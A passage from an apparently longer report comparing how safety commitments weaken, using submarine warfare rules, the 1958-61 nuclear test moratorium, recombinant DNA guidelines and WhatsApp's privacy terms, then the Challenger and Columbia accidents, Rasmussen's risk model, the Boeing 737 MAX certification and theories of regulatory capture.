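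Britain, the United States and Japan ratified these rules. Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but the submarine article had no time limit, according to lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936). A protocol signed that November repeated the article word for word so that other states could join, and now has 53 parties. In 1935, Germany had offered to follow the rules whatever other states did. When the First Lord of the Admiralty told the House of Commons about this offer, Aneurin Bevan asked whether a nation on the verge of defeat would keep to the rules if it could win by breaking them. The First Lord replied that this would mean "a policy of despair", since nobody could then make a treaty with anyone.

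The rules were also hard to follow. A submarine has too small a crew to search ships and no room for their passengers, and even one gun on a merchant ship is a serious threat to a surfaced submarine. Yet the treaty protected armed and unarmed merchant ships equally. Hyman Rickover, then a junior American naval officer, predicted in 1935 that states would ignore the treaty for this reason.

Rickover's prediction appears in HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, Richard Frank's review of a book by the naval officer and historian Joel Holwitt. The review also describes how the US Navy abandoned the rules in stages. In December 1940 a new war plan allowed fleet commanders to close areas of the Pacific to merchant ships, which they could capture there but not sink. In February 1941 Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, told the commander in Asia to assume that Japan's military controlled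 all shipping in such areas. By September Stark and his chief planner had decided to order unrestricted submarine warfare as soon as war broke out, without waiting for a Japanese violation that would justify retaliation. Stark sent the order at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

*Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) reports that American submarines had sunk 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling almost 4.8 million tons, by the end of the war. Japan had started the war with about 6.3 million tons of merchant shipping. About 27,000 of its 122,000 merchant sailors died, and the blockade left soldiers and civilians starving.

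The Navy never changed the written rule. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried a letter authorising it to do what the Navy's instructions prohibited. When the Navy reissued those instructions in April 1944, they still required submarines to obey the 1930 article. The Navy also wrote no new limits to replace the old ones. One commander, Slade Cutter, was disgusted after sinking three fishing boats and asked his admiral what to do about them, and the admiral told him to follow his conscience. Another commander, Dudley Morton, ordered his crew to fire on survivors of a sunken transport, many of whom turned out to be Indian prisoners of war. Holwitt considers that shooting a direct consequence of the decision to wage unrestricted warfare.

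Holwitt argues that strategy made the American decision necessary, though Germany's conduct and the failings of the treaty made it easier. Japan could not fight without imports, and the Navy's plan for defeating it depended on cutting them off. Under American doctrine before the war, submarines could attack convoys, troopships and clearly armed merchant ships, but were not even to try to stop and search a merchant ship sailing alone. Japan had no systematic convoys until March 1944, so most of its ships would have got through. The dates rule out retaliation as the motive. Officials in Washington had planned the order months earlier, and when they sent it they probably didn't know that a Japanese submarine had sunk an unarmed American merchant ship within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

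The United States planned its breach while it was still at peace, whereas Bevan had imagined a nation close to defeat. This suggests that a large military advantage can be enough reason for a breach.

It is unclear who made the decision. Holwitt found no document showing that Stark discussed the order with President Roosevelt or the navy secretary, and concludes that the Navy acted almost entirely without civilian approval. Frank doubts that Roosevelt, who followed naval affairs closely, knew nothing about the order. If Holwitt is right, the officers who dropped the promise had no authority to do so.

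The protocol remained law after the war. The Nuremberg tribunal found the German admiral Karl Dönitz guilty of violating it, as CIMSEC's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* recounts. But the tribunal did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that his own submarines fought the same way from the first day of the war. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Proces-Verbale relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* (1936) still lists the protocol as in force.

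### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes growing alarm about the fallout, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. That August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The Soviet Union was still testing a week after the talks opened, so in November Eisenhower quoted the offer in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958).

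The American promise weakened well before anyone broke the moratorium. The United States extended its suspension by two months, to the end of 1959, and TIME reported that the Soviet Union had in turn promised not to test again until somebody else did. As the extension ran out, Eisenhower declared that the United States was "free to resume" testing and promised only to announce any resumption in advance (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). In private, Secretary of State Christian Herter proposed thinking of the moratorium as continuing week to week, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*.

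The armed forces on both sides wanted to test. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the moratorium was delaying weapons development and endangering national security. Kennedy, who became president in 1961, had misgivings about ending it. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it was resuming tests, and began two days later. On 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, Kennedy ordered underground tests. American tests in the atmosphere followed in April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

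According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin later said that his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead in weapons development. American intelligence analysts thought politics had also mattered. In the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), they judged that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to test first and take the blame. By July or August this looked unlikely, and the dispute over West Berlin gave Moscow a political reason to go ahead. The U.S. State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* puts the decision in late July, after many months of preparation at the test sites. The analysts were guessing at an adversary's motives and could easily have been wrong, but they agreed with Tsarapkin about the military one. The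 United States had not tested, so the Soviet Union seems to have broken the moratorium mainly to catch up.

Kennedy could more plausibly say that he was responding to a rival, but some of his advisers doubted that he had to. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the country would be safe without atmospheric tests, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, saw no need to respond in kind. In *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, Moore found archival evidence that the British were very reluctant to test, and no strong lobbying for tests by the military or atomic scientists. The pressure Kennedy faced was therefore not inevitable in a nuclear state.

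The three governments could not agree to ban all tests, because the United States wanted inspectors to check whether suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union were earthquakes or explosions. It first asked for 20 inspections a year and later considered 8 to 10 enough, while the Soviet Union offered two or three at most and finally none. Tests above ground were easier to detect from a distance, so in August 1963 the three governments signed a narrower treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

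The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty on condition that underground testing continued, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The superpowers had given up the tests that they could monitor and that their armed forces could do without. France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Burr and Montford consider the treaty a significant success for public health because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but they note that it furthered the arms race by making underground tests routine.

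### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982

In 1973 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to alert the US National Academy of Sciences to possible dangers from recombinant DNA. A committee chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg followed up in July 1974 with a letter in *Science* and *Nature*, asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and experiments that would insert DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 a meeting at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with precautions that increased with the estimated danger.

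The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American biology, turned this principle into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and required weakened bacteria for riskier work. They also prohibited some experiments for the time being, including the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment. They were compulsory for researchers with NIH funding but not for private companies, although many submitted their plans voluntarily.

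Evidence about the danger then began to accumulate. Much of the research used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into the cause of an epidemic. NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then carried out one of the feared experiments. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

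NIH relaxed the guidelines in steps. The first major revision, in December 1978, came after a long struggle with the department that oversees NIH. Fredrickson, then NIH director, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he took the draft to China and answered the health secretary's instructions by cable from Peking. In January 1980, NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with K-12, a strain used in about 80 percent of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Smaller revisions came roughly every three months. For each one, the public could comment, an advisory committee discussed the proposal in open session, and the NIH director made the final decision. The committee had gained 14 members at the end of 1978, including six who were not biologists.

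Critics thought NIH was moving faster than its evidence justified. The polyoma experiments covered one virus and one weakened strain, and the results appeared in print only after the 1978 revision. A few preparations made with a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of the polyoma DNA did infect mice when injected, though much less readily than polyoma itself. The historian Susan Wright later argued that the specialists at Falmouth had narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, even though an altered strain might harm laboratory workers without spreading widely.

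New evidence is nevertheless the best-supported cause. Researchers had other reasons to welcome looser rules, because containment slowed their work and the first biotechnology companies were being founded. But they would have had much the same reasons if the mice had fallen ill, and NIH would then have found it much harder to relax the rules. NIH also kept revising the rules instead of abolishing them, and its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (2002) were still in force more than 25 years after the first version.

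### WhatsApp and Facebook, 2014 to 2016

The WhatsApp case is useful because a regulator investigated what Facebook knew, although a promise of privacy is a safety commitment only in a loose sense. Facebook announced in February 2014 that it would buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum assured users that nothing would change for them. A month later, he wrote that he would not have agreed to the deal if it had meant giving up WhatsApp's values, which included collecting little personal data.

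When the European Commission reviewed the purchase, it asked Facebook whether it could reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook users' accounts automatically. Facebook said it could not, according to Pfeifle's *EU Commission fines Facebook 110M euros*. In August 2016 WhatsApp published new terms that allowed it to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The change let Facebook use WhatsApp data to target advertising, although existing users had a short time to refuse.

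In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading the merger review. It found that the matching was already possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this (Digital Watch, *European Commission fines Facebook €110 million for misleading or incorrect information*). The fine was the first of its kind under the 2004 merger rules (European Sources Online, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, called it "proportionate and deterrent" (European Commission, *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover*, 2017). But the Commission did not rule on the broken assurance to users, and the fine was less than 1 percent of the purchase price.

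Srinivasan (2019), in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, offers a general explanation for changes like this one. According to Financial Advisor's summary of her argument, *Facebook Grew Too Big to Care About Users' Privacy*, Facebook attracted users from MySpace and other early rivals partly by presenting itself as protective of privacy. Once people could hardly do without Facebook, the company could reverse its promises not to collect certain data about their activity online. Srinivasan calls the resulting surveillance a form of monopoly rent, meaning that a dominant company takes privacy from its users instead of money. In On the Media's *The Cost of Facebook's Monopoly is User Privacy* (2020), she dates the decisive change to June 2014, when she says Google left social media.

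The dates match less closely than they seem to, because Google kept its Google+ network open to the public until 2019. Critics also question whether Facebook broke any promises. In Digitopoly's *Are broken promises an antitrust violation?* (2019), an economist who was an early Facebook user writes that he did not read the company's statements as promises. He also thinks Facebook became dominant without violating antitrust law. *Facebook Is Not An Illegal Monopoly*, a rebuttal published by Limarzi (2020), disputes the legal claim too.

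Srinivasan's argument is mainly about Facebook's own network, and it fits WhatsApp only in part. WhatsApp changed its terms after Facebook, a competitor, bought it, as the dominance account predicts. But Facebook made its money from advertising and had paid $19 billion for a service with very little revenue, so it might have changed the terms even in a competitive market. Other messaging apps were available in 2016, although a user who switched would have had to persuade friends to follow. Market power is a plausible cause of WhatsApp's change, but the change of ownership is better documented.

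### How the cases fare on the four tests

The table shows the results of the tests for telling erosion from justified revision. It lists the Soviet and American decisions to resume nuclear testing separately because their results differ.

| Change | New evidence about the danger? | Reason stated in advance? | Made when keeping the promise became costly? | Public explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
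| American submarine order, 1941 | No | No | Yes, on the first day of war | No, and the old rule stayed in print |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1961 | No | No, it had promised not to test first | Yes, during the Berlin crisis | Yes, but about the arms race |
| American nuclear tests, 1961–62 | No | Yes, in 1958 | Yes, days after the first Soviet tests | Yes |
| NIH guidelines, 1978–82 | Yes, but incomplete | Partly | Partly, as research expanded | Yes, in open session |
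| WhatsApp's terms, 2016 | No | No | Yes, once its owner wanted the data | Yes, in the new terms |

Only the NIH revisions pass the test of new evidence, and I think they were largely justified. The scientists at Asilomar had said that precautions should change as knowledge of the risks improved. That explains the reasons for a change better than a general right to amend does, although they did not say which results would be enough. The critics' objections are strongest against the 1978 revision, which came before the polyoma results.

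The American decision to resume nuclear testing passes two of this report's tests but still counts as erosion. Eisenhower's original condition worked like a competitor clause, but a Soviet explosion did not make American fallout less harmful. Kennedy at first preserved part of the protection by ordering tests "with no fallout" in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961). He gave that up when he resumed atmospheric testing nearly eight months later.

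The Soviet entry for advance notice is debatable. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and on a literal reading of the Soviet promise, that test freed the Soviet Union to resume its own. But the Soviet Union waited another eighteen months, so the French test is unlikely to have been its motive.

The submarine order is the clearest case of erosion, but an outsider could have missed it for some time because the planning was secret and the published instructions still contained the old rule. In the earlier list of six ways to weaken a promise, this was non-performance.

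### Comparing the causes

The earlier condition for keeping a promise, G < pF + R, captures much of the difference between these cases. G is the gain from breaking the promise, pF the expected penalty and R the loss of reputation. In 1941 G was enormous, because the Navy believed that breaking the rule would help to win the war, and pF was small, because nobody was likely to punish a victorious power. For the Soviet Union in 1961, R seems to have been important. If the American analysts were right, Soviet leaders put off testing for months in the hope that the United States would take the blame. The Berlin crisis then reduced R, because frightening other countries had become part of the purpose of testing.

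WhatsApp was unlikely to lose many users over the change, because anyone who left would have had to persuade their friends to leave too. The change led to only one penalty, which was for a different offence.

The condition excludes the recombinant DNA case because NIH learned more about the danger itself, which left less reason to keep the original restrictions, whatever anyone gained by relaxing them. NIH also paid for experiments whose results could have gone against the researchers it funded. Those researchers had more reason than most people who make safety commitments to care whether the work was dangerous, since they would have been among the first infected. In the other cases, the danger fell mainly on people who had no part in the decision, such as merchant sailors, children drinking contaminated milk or users of an app.

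A rival's conduct only partly explains why these restraints were dropped or relaxed. It clearly prompted Kennedy's decision to resume American nuclear testing, six days after the Soviet announcement. But the Soviet Union broke the moratorium although the United States had not tested, the US Navy decided on unrestricted warfare months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and WhatsApp relaxed its privacy terms after a competitor had bought it.

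### The problem with choosing cases by their outcome

These four cases were chosen because in each one somebody dropped or relaxed a restraint. They can show how promises weaken, but not how often this happens or whether a suspected cause makes it more likely.

Suppose that 10 out of 40 commitments later weaken, and that rivals put pressure on whoever made the commitment in 8 of those 10 cases and in 24 of the 30 cases where the commitment held. Pressure from rivals was then present in 80 percent of both groups, so it doesn't help predict which commitments will survive. Someone who studied only the 10 that weakened would miss this and conclude that rivalry weakens commitments.

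The political scientist Barbara Geddes gave an example of this mistake in 1990. Scholars who studied a few fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that the governments there repressed trade unions and inferred that repression helped growth. When Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries, the relationship largely disappeared.

Commitments that hold quietly are hard to study because a company that keeps its word rarely prompts an inquiry or a leaked memorandum, which leaves historians little to write about. Better-known successes, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in laboratories, are not a fair sample of the commitments that held.

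In the Second World War, the main belligerents abandoned the submarine rules but largely refrained from using poison gas against one another, although Japan used it in China. Military necessity can't fully explain the difference, because they were fighting for survival in both cases. The usual explanation for the restraint on gas is fear of retaliation in kind. A submarine campaign against Japan carried less of this risk, because Japan had little capacity to blockade the United States.

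Even within a single case, identifying the cause requires guessing what would otherwise have happened. Holwitt thinks the United States would have turned to unrestricted submarine warfare sooner or later. But he also lists decisions that might have changed the outcome, such as a treaty banning guns on merchant ships, and admits he cannot say where they would have led. The sources are also uneven. Historians can read the US Navy's planning papers, but much of the evidence here about Soviet motives comes from American analysts.

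Looking only at dropped promises also makes history seem more like a steady decline than it was. For many technologies, protection grew after people had come to depend on them. American steamboats carried passengers for decades before Congress imposed effective safety rules, and the federal government first required seat belts in new cars in 1968, after Americans had been driving for more than sixty years. Nobody had promised these protections when the technologies were new, so a study of early promises would not include them.

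## Accident investigations: how standards slip inside organisations

In each of the historical cases, somebody decided to drop a restraint. Inside a large organisation, a safety standard can also slip through a series of small technical judgements, without anyone deciding to lower it. Outsiders rarely see this happen. Most of the detailed evidence comes from organisations that have had a disaster, because investigators can then demand the memos and question the engineers.

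### The O-rings on the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA, the American space agency. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas even to touch the rings. NASA also required a system like this one to be able to suffer a failure and still end the mission safely. This was an internal standard, not a public promise, but the astronauts, members of Congress and schoolteacher who flew on the shuttle depended on it.

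Doubts about the joint began well before the shuttle first flew in April 1981. In a 1977 test, engineers filled a booster casing with water under pressure, and the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. Thiokol did not think the test showed a serious problem, and NASA kept the design. In 1980 NASA classified the joint as having a working backup, although, according to the same document, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first one failed late.

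| Date | What engineers found | Why the shuttle kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring. | Nobody raised it at the reviews before the next flight. |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the backup might not work once the joint opened. | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the requirement for one in March 1983. |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded two first rings on a single flight. | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a test. |
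| January 1985 | After the coldest launch so far, soot had passed first rings and heat had reached a backup. | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". |
| June 1985 | On an April flight, a first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches. | NASA formally barred further launches until someone addressed the problem, then waived the bar for every flight. |

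The safety margin in 1984 was only about 5 percent, and the calculation behind it assumed that the first ring would seal. When a first ring failed to seal, managers blamed a leak check done at too low a pressure and raised the pressure. But the check itself was causing damage, because the high-pressure air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, which let hot gas reach them. In the joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 and then 88 percent as the pressure went up. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection but kept the high pressure because a lower-pressure test could miss a ring that was not sealing.

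In December 1985, Thiokol asked NASA to mark the problem as closed, although its own engineers were still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the commission that he did so "because I was asked to". Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA staff entered the problem as closed, which their managers later called an error.

On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in temperatures below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The managers looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. In joints of the kind that failed, damage had occurred on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66 or above. Leaving out the undamaged flights is the same mistake as studying only the commitments that weakened. Thiokol's management overruled its engineers, and NASA launched with the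 joint at 31 degrees.

### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake but not misconduct. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that nobody had broken the rules or knowingly gambled with lives. She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standard because earlier ones caused no disaster. At each review, the engineers compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, no longer with the original standard of no damage.

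In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings seemed weak at the time. A flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. They thought the damage of January 1985 was unlikely to recur because the cold had been so unusual. Once erosion became frequent, they took it as a sign that the booster was behaving as predicted.

Senior managers depended on the project engineers' analysis and saw less of it at each higher level of review, a problem Vaughan calls structural secrecy. In February 1985, an 18-page briefing on the O-rings had shrunk to a single chart by the time it reached NASA headquarters, and the chart did not mention temperature. The Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference the night before the launch.

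Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return encouraged managers to lower their standards a little further. Vaughan rejected the comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that engineering analysis and successful later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

Her account fits the managers better than some of the engineers. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his company in writing that a failure of the joint could kill people. That October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report on the repair team's slow progress with the word "HELP!" These engineers had not come to see the damage as normal, but they could not get the flights stopped.

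In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones argues that the mistake came much earlier, during the Apollo moon programme, when NASA stopped estimating the risk of fatal accidents because the estimates were so alarming. The shuttle's designers therefore accepted a high and unknown risk from the start. If Jones is right, a gradual decline in standards only partly explains the Challenger accident.

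The O-ring decisions are also hard to judge by the four tests for telling erosion from justified revision, because the engineers had new evidence each time. They had measurements, a calculation and laboratory tests. But they also relied on past safe flights, which proved little. Even if each flight had a 3 percent chance of ending in disaster, NASA would have had a 48 percent chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. And when the damage exceeded the calculated maximum, managers found a reason to keep flying, although they should have treated exceeding their own limit as evidence of danger.

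### What calling the shuttle "operational" changed

NASA declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights. It planned to launch more often, and the shuttle carried satellites and passengers. Engineers expect to stop an experimental vehicle when it behaves strangely, while customers expect an operational one to leave on time. By 1986 the burden of proof had reversed. The commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that NASA had required its contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

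The label alone cannot explain the O-ring decisions, because the first damage went unreported months before NASA adopted it. Richard Truly, who ran NASA's human spaceflight when the shuttle returned to service, thought nobody inside the programme had been fooled by the label. Dependence on the shuttle probably mattered more. The United States had made the shuttle its principal way of launching things into space, and the commission blamed this reliance for relentless pressure to fly more often. A permanent repair would have caused long delays for everyone waiting for a launch.

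### What happened to the reforms after Challenger

NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster and returning the shuttle to flight. It moved control of the programme to headquarters, began tracking anomalies over time and opened a new safety office. On 1 February 2003, after 87 more successful missions, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had damaged Columbia's wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles since the first flight, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter.

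The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA's safety reforms after the Challenger accident eroded. Some were incomplete from the beginning. The Rogers Commission had wanted the new safety office to have direct authority over safety throughout NASA, but each space centre kept its own safety staff, who answered to the centre's director. The shuttle programme's budget then lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade, and its workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. NASA cut safety staff on the assumption that contractors would take over their work, and the board found one person who held at least three safety positions.

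The International Space Station had come to depend on the shuttle for crews, supplies and parts, and each launch delay set the station back. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers set a deadline to deal with the problem, then moved the deadline to after Columbia's flight.

Vaughan adds that the commission had mostly blamed individual managers and procedures, so NASA corrected those. The commission's recommendations did not extend to the White House and Congress, whose budgets helped create the pressure to fly. The safe missions also made the cuts look justified. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board said it had no confidence in "renewed post-accident vigilance" as a basis for flying the shuttle for more than a few years.

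Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the board's agreement with her does not independently confirm her theory. She warns that the second accident makes the reforms look worse than they were, since nobody can count the accidents they prevented. In 1989 the government's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the shuttle was 98 percent reliable, NASA had an even chance of losing one within 34 flights. NASA lost two in 113 flights, or just under 2 percent. Two accidents are too few to show whether the shuttle became safer after 1986.

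### Rasmussen's model

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a general model of how work becomes dangerous without anyone intending it. He pictured all the ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. Beyond one the firm fails financially, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work causes accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier methods to avoid overload. Both move the work towards the accident boundary. People also vary what they do from day to day, so someone eventually crosses it.

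In a well-protected system, people get little warning that they are close to this boundary. If one safeguard fails and another works, nothing happens, so the first may stay broken for years. Each group's margin for error then depends on whether other groups have maintained their safeguards. For example, managers tolerated damage to the first O-ring partly because they trusted the second, even though NASA had officially stopped counting on it years earlier.

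Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises Rasmussen's argument that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who compares their conduct with the rulebook can always find an "error" afterwards. Punishing the person blamed leaves the pressures in place. Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the boundary visible instead. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he argues that companies under competition need indicators of it because managers never stop adapting the work.

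The model is qualitative and gives no way to calculate how close an organisation is to the boundary. It also predicts declining safety too widely, since almost every business faces pressure on costs and workload, yet many have become safer. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, but flying is far safer than it was fifty years ago. Something must counteract these pressures, and in aviation much of that is the regulator's job.

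### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, where a single sensor could trigger it. In October 2018 false readings from that sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

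The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but it has long delegated part of the work to manufacturers' employees. It used to appoint them individually, but under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them itself. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

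In September 2020 the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the findings of an 18-month investigation. They described intense pressure at Boeing to keep to the schedule and avoid expensive pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator sessions. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of its pilots had needed more than ten. Boeing did not give the FAA this result. In a 2016 company survey of employees who did work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

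The committee also found serious failures at the FAA. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months later.

Vaughan found that many people at NASA knew about the damage to the shuttle's O-rings but misjudged it, whereas the House investigators found that Boeing had withheld information. The MAX was also new, so nobody had years of safe flights to reassure them.

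Other investigators were less critical of delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was sound. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors in the Lion Air crash, including a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance. The FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. A regulator without that money has to rely on the manufacturer's knowledge. Frontier AI developers also rely largely on their own staff to test their models, and usually no regulator could take over the work.

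Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot's input. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who does certification work on its behalf, and must check the assumptions behind critical new features before delegating their certification. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties for supervisors who interfere with the employees doing the FAA's work.

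Within two years, Congress weakened a part of the law that required modern crew-alerting systems in any airliner certified after December 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX by then, and Congress exempted them. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer with similar cockpits. In return, Congress required other safety improvements across the MAX fleet, which offset some of the lost protection. But the exemption came just as the original rule became expensive to follow, and the law had set no conditions for granting one.

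### When is a regulator captured?

Many critics said Boeing had captured the FAA. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), an early account of how agencies decline, the political scientist Marver Bernstein wrote that they tend to go through a life cycle. After long public anger about an abuse, legislators create an agency. It begins energetically but lacks experience, while the companies it regulates have skilled lawyers. Once the public loses interest, the agency avoids conflict and comes to see the industry's health as part of its job. In old age it mainly protects the existing order, until a scandal prompts reform.

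The FAA's creation fits the first stage of Bernstein's cycle, since Congress set up the agency in 1958, two years after a collision over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, described something like the last stage. But the cycle has no timetable, and the FAA's supposed old age coincided with an exceptional domestic safety record. The major American airlines and their regional partners went almost sixteen years, from 2009 to 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. That record doesn't show that the FAA's oversight was sound, however, because the agency had certified the planes in the MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

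In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit from the start, rather than gradually capturing the regulator. A company may gain millions from a favourable rule that costs each voter a few dollars, so only the company organises. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes, had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938. Within a few years, however, Congress deregulated the airlines over the objections of most of them, which suggests that industry does not always get its way. The board closed in 1985.

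Both theories make it easy to describe any lenient decision as capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture should first describe what the public interest required, in a way that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to cause a substantial part of it.

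In the MAX case, the public interest is reasonably clear, since the FAA's own rules aim to prevent a single failure from causing a catastrophe. Policy moved towards Boeing's interest as the FAA delegated more work to manufacturers, which had lobbied Congress for this change. The best evidence comes from House investigators, who described two decisions in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, one about the MAX's rudder cables and the other about lightning protection on another Boeing plane.

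The evidence of capture is weaker for MCAS itself. Some of the FAA officials who approved the plane did not know how powerful the software had become. A regulator that is missing vital facts may approve a dangerous plane even if it is trying to protect the public. A staff shortage could have had the same effect, although lobbying may be one reason for it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, capture is plausible for some decisions, but it doesn't explain the whole failure.

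Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the agency, from weak capture, where the agency does less good than it should. Even the harshest findings about the FAA point to weak capture. That would call for strengthening the agency, as Congress tried to do in 2020, whereas Stigler's theory gives more reason to abolish it.

### Would investigators have seen it coming?

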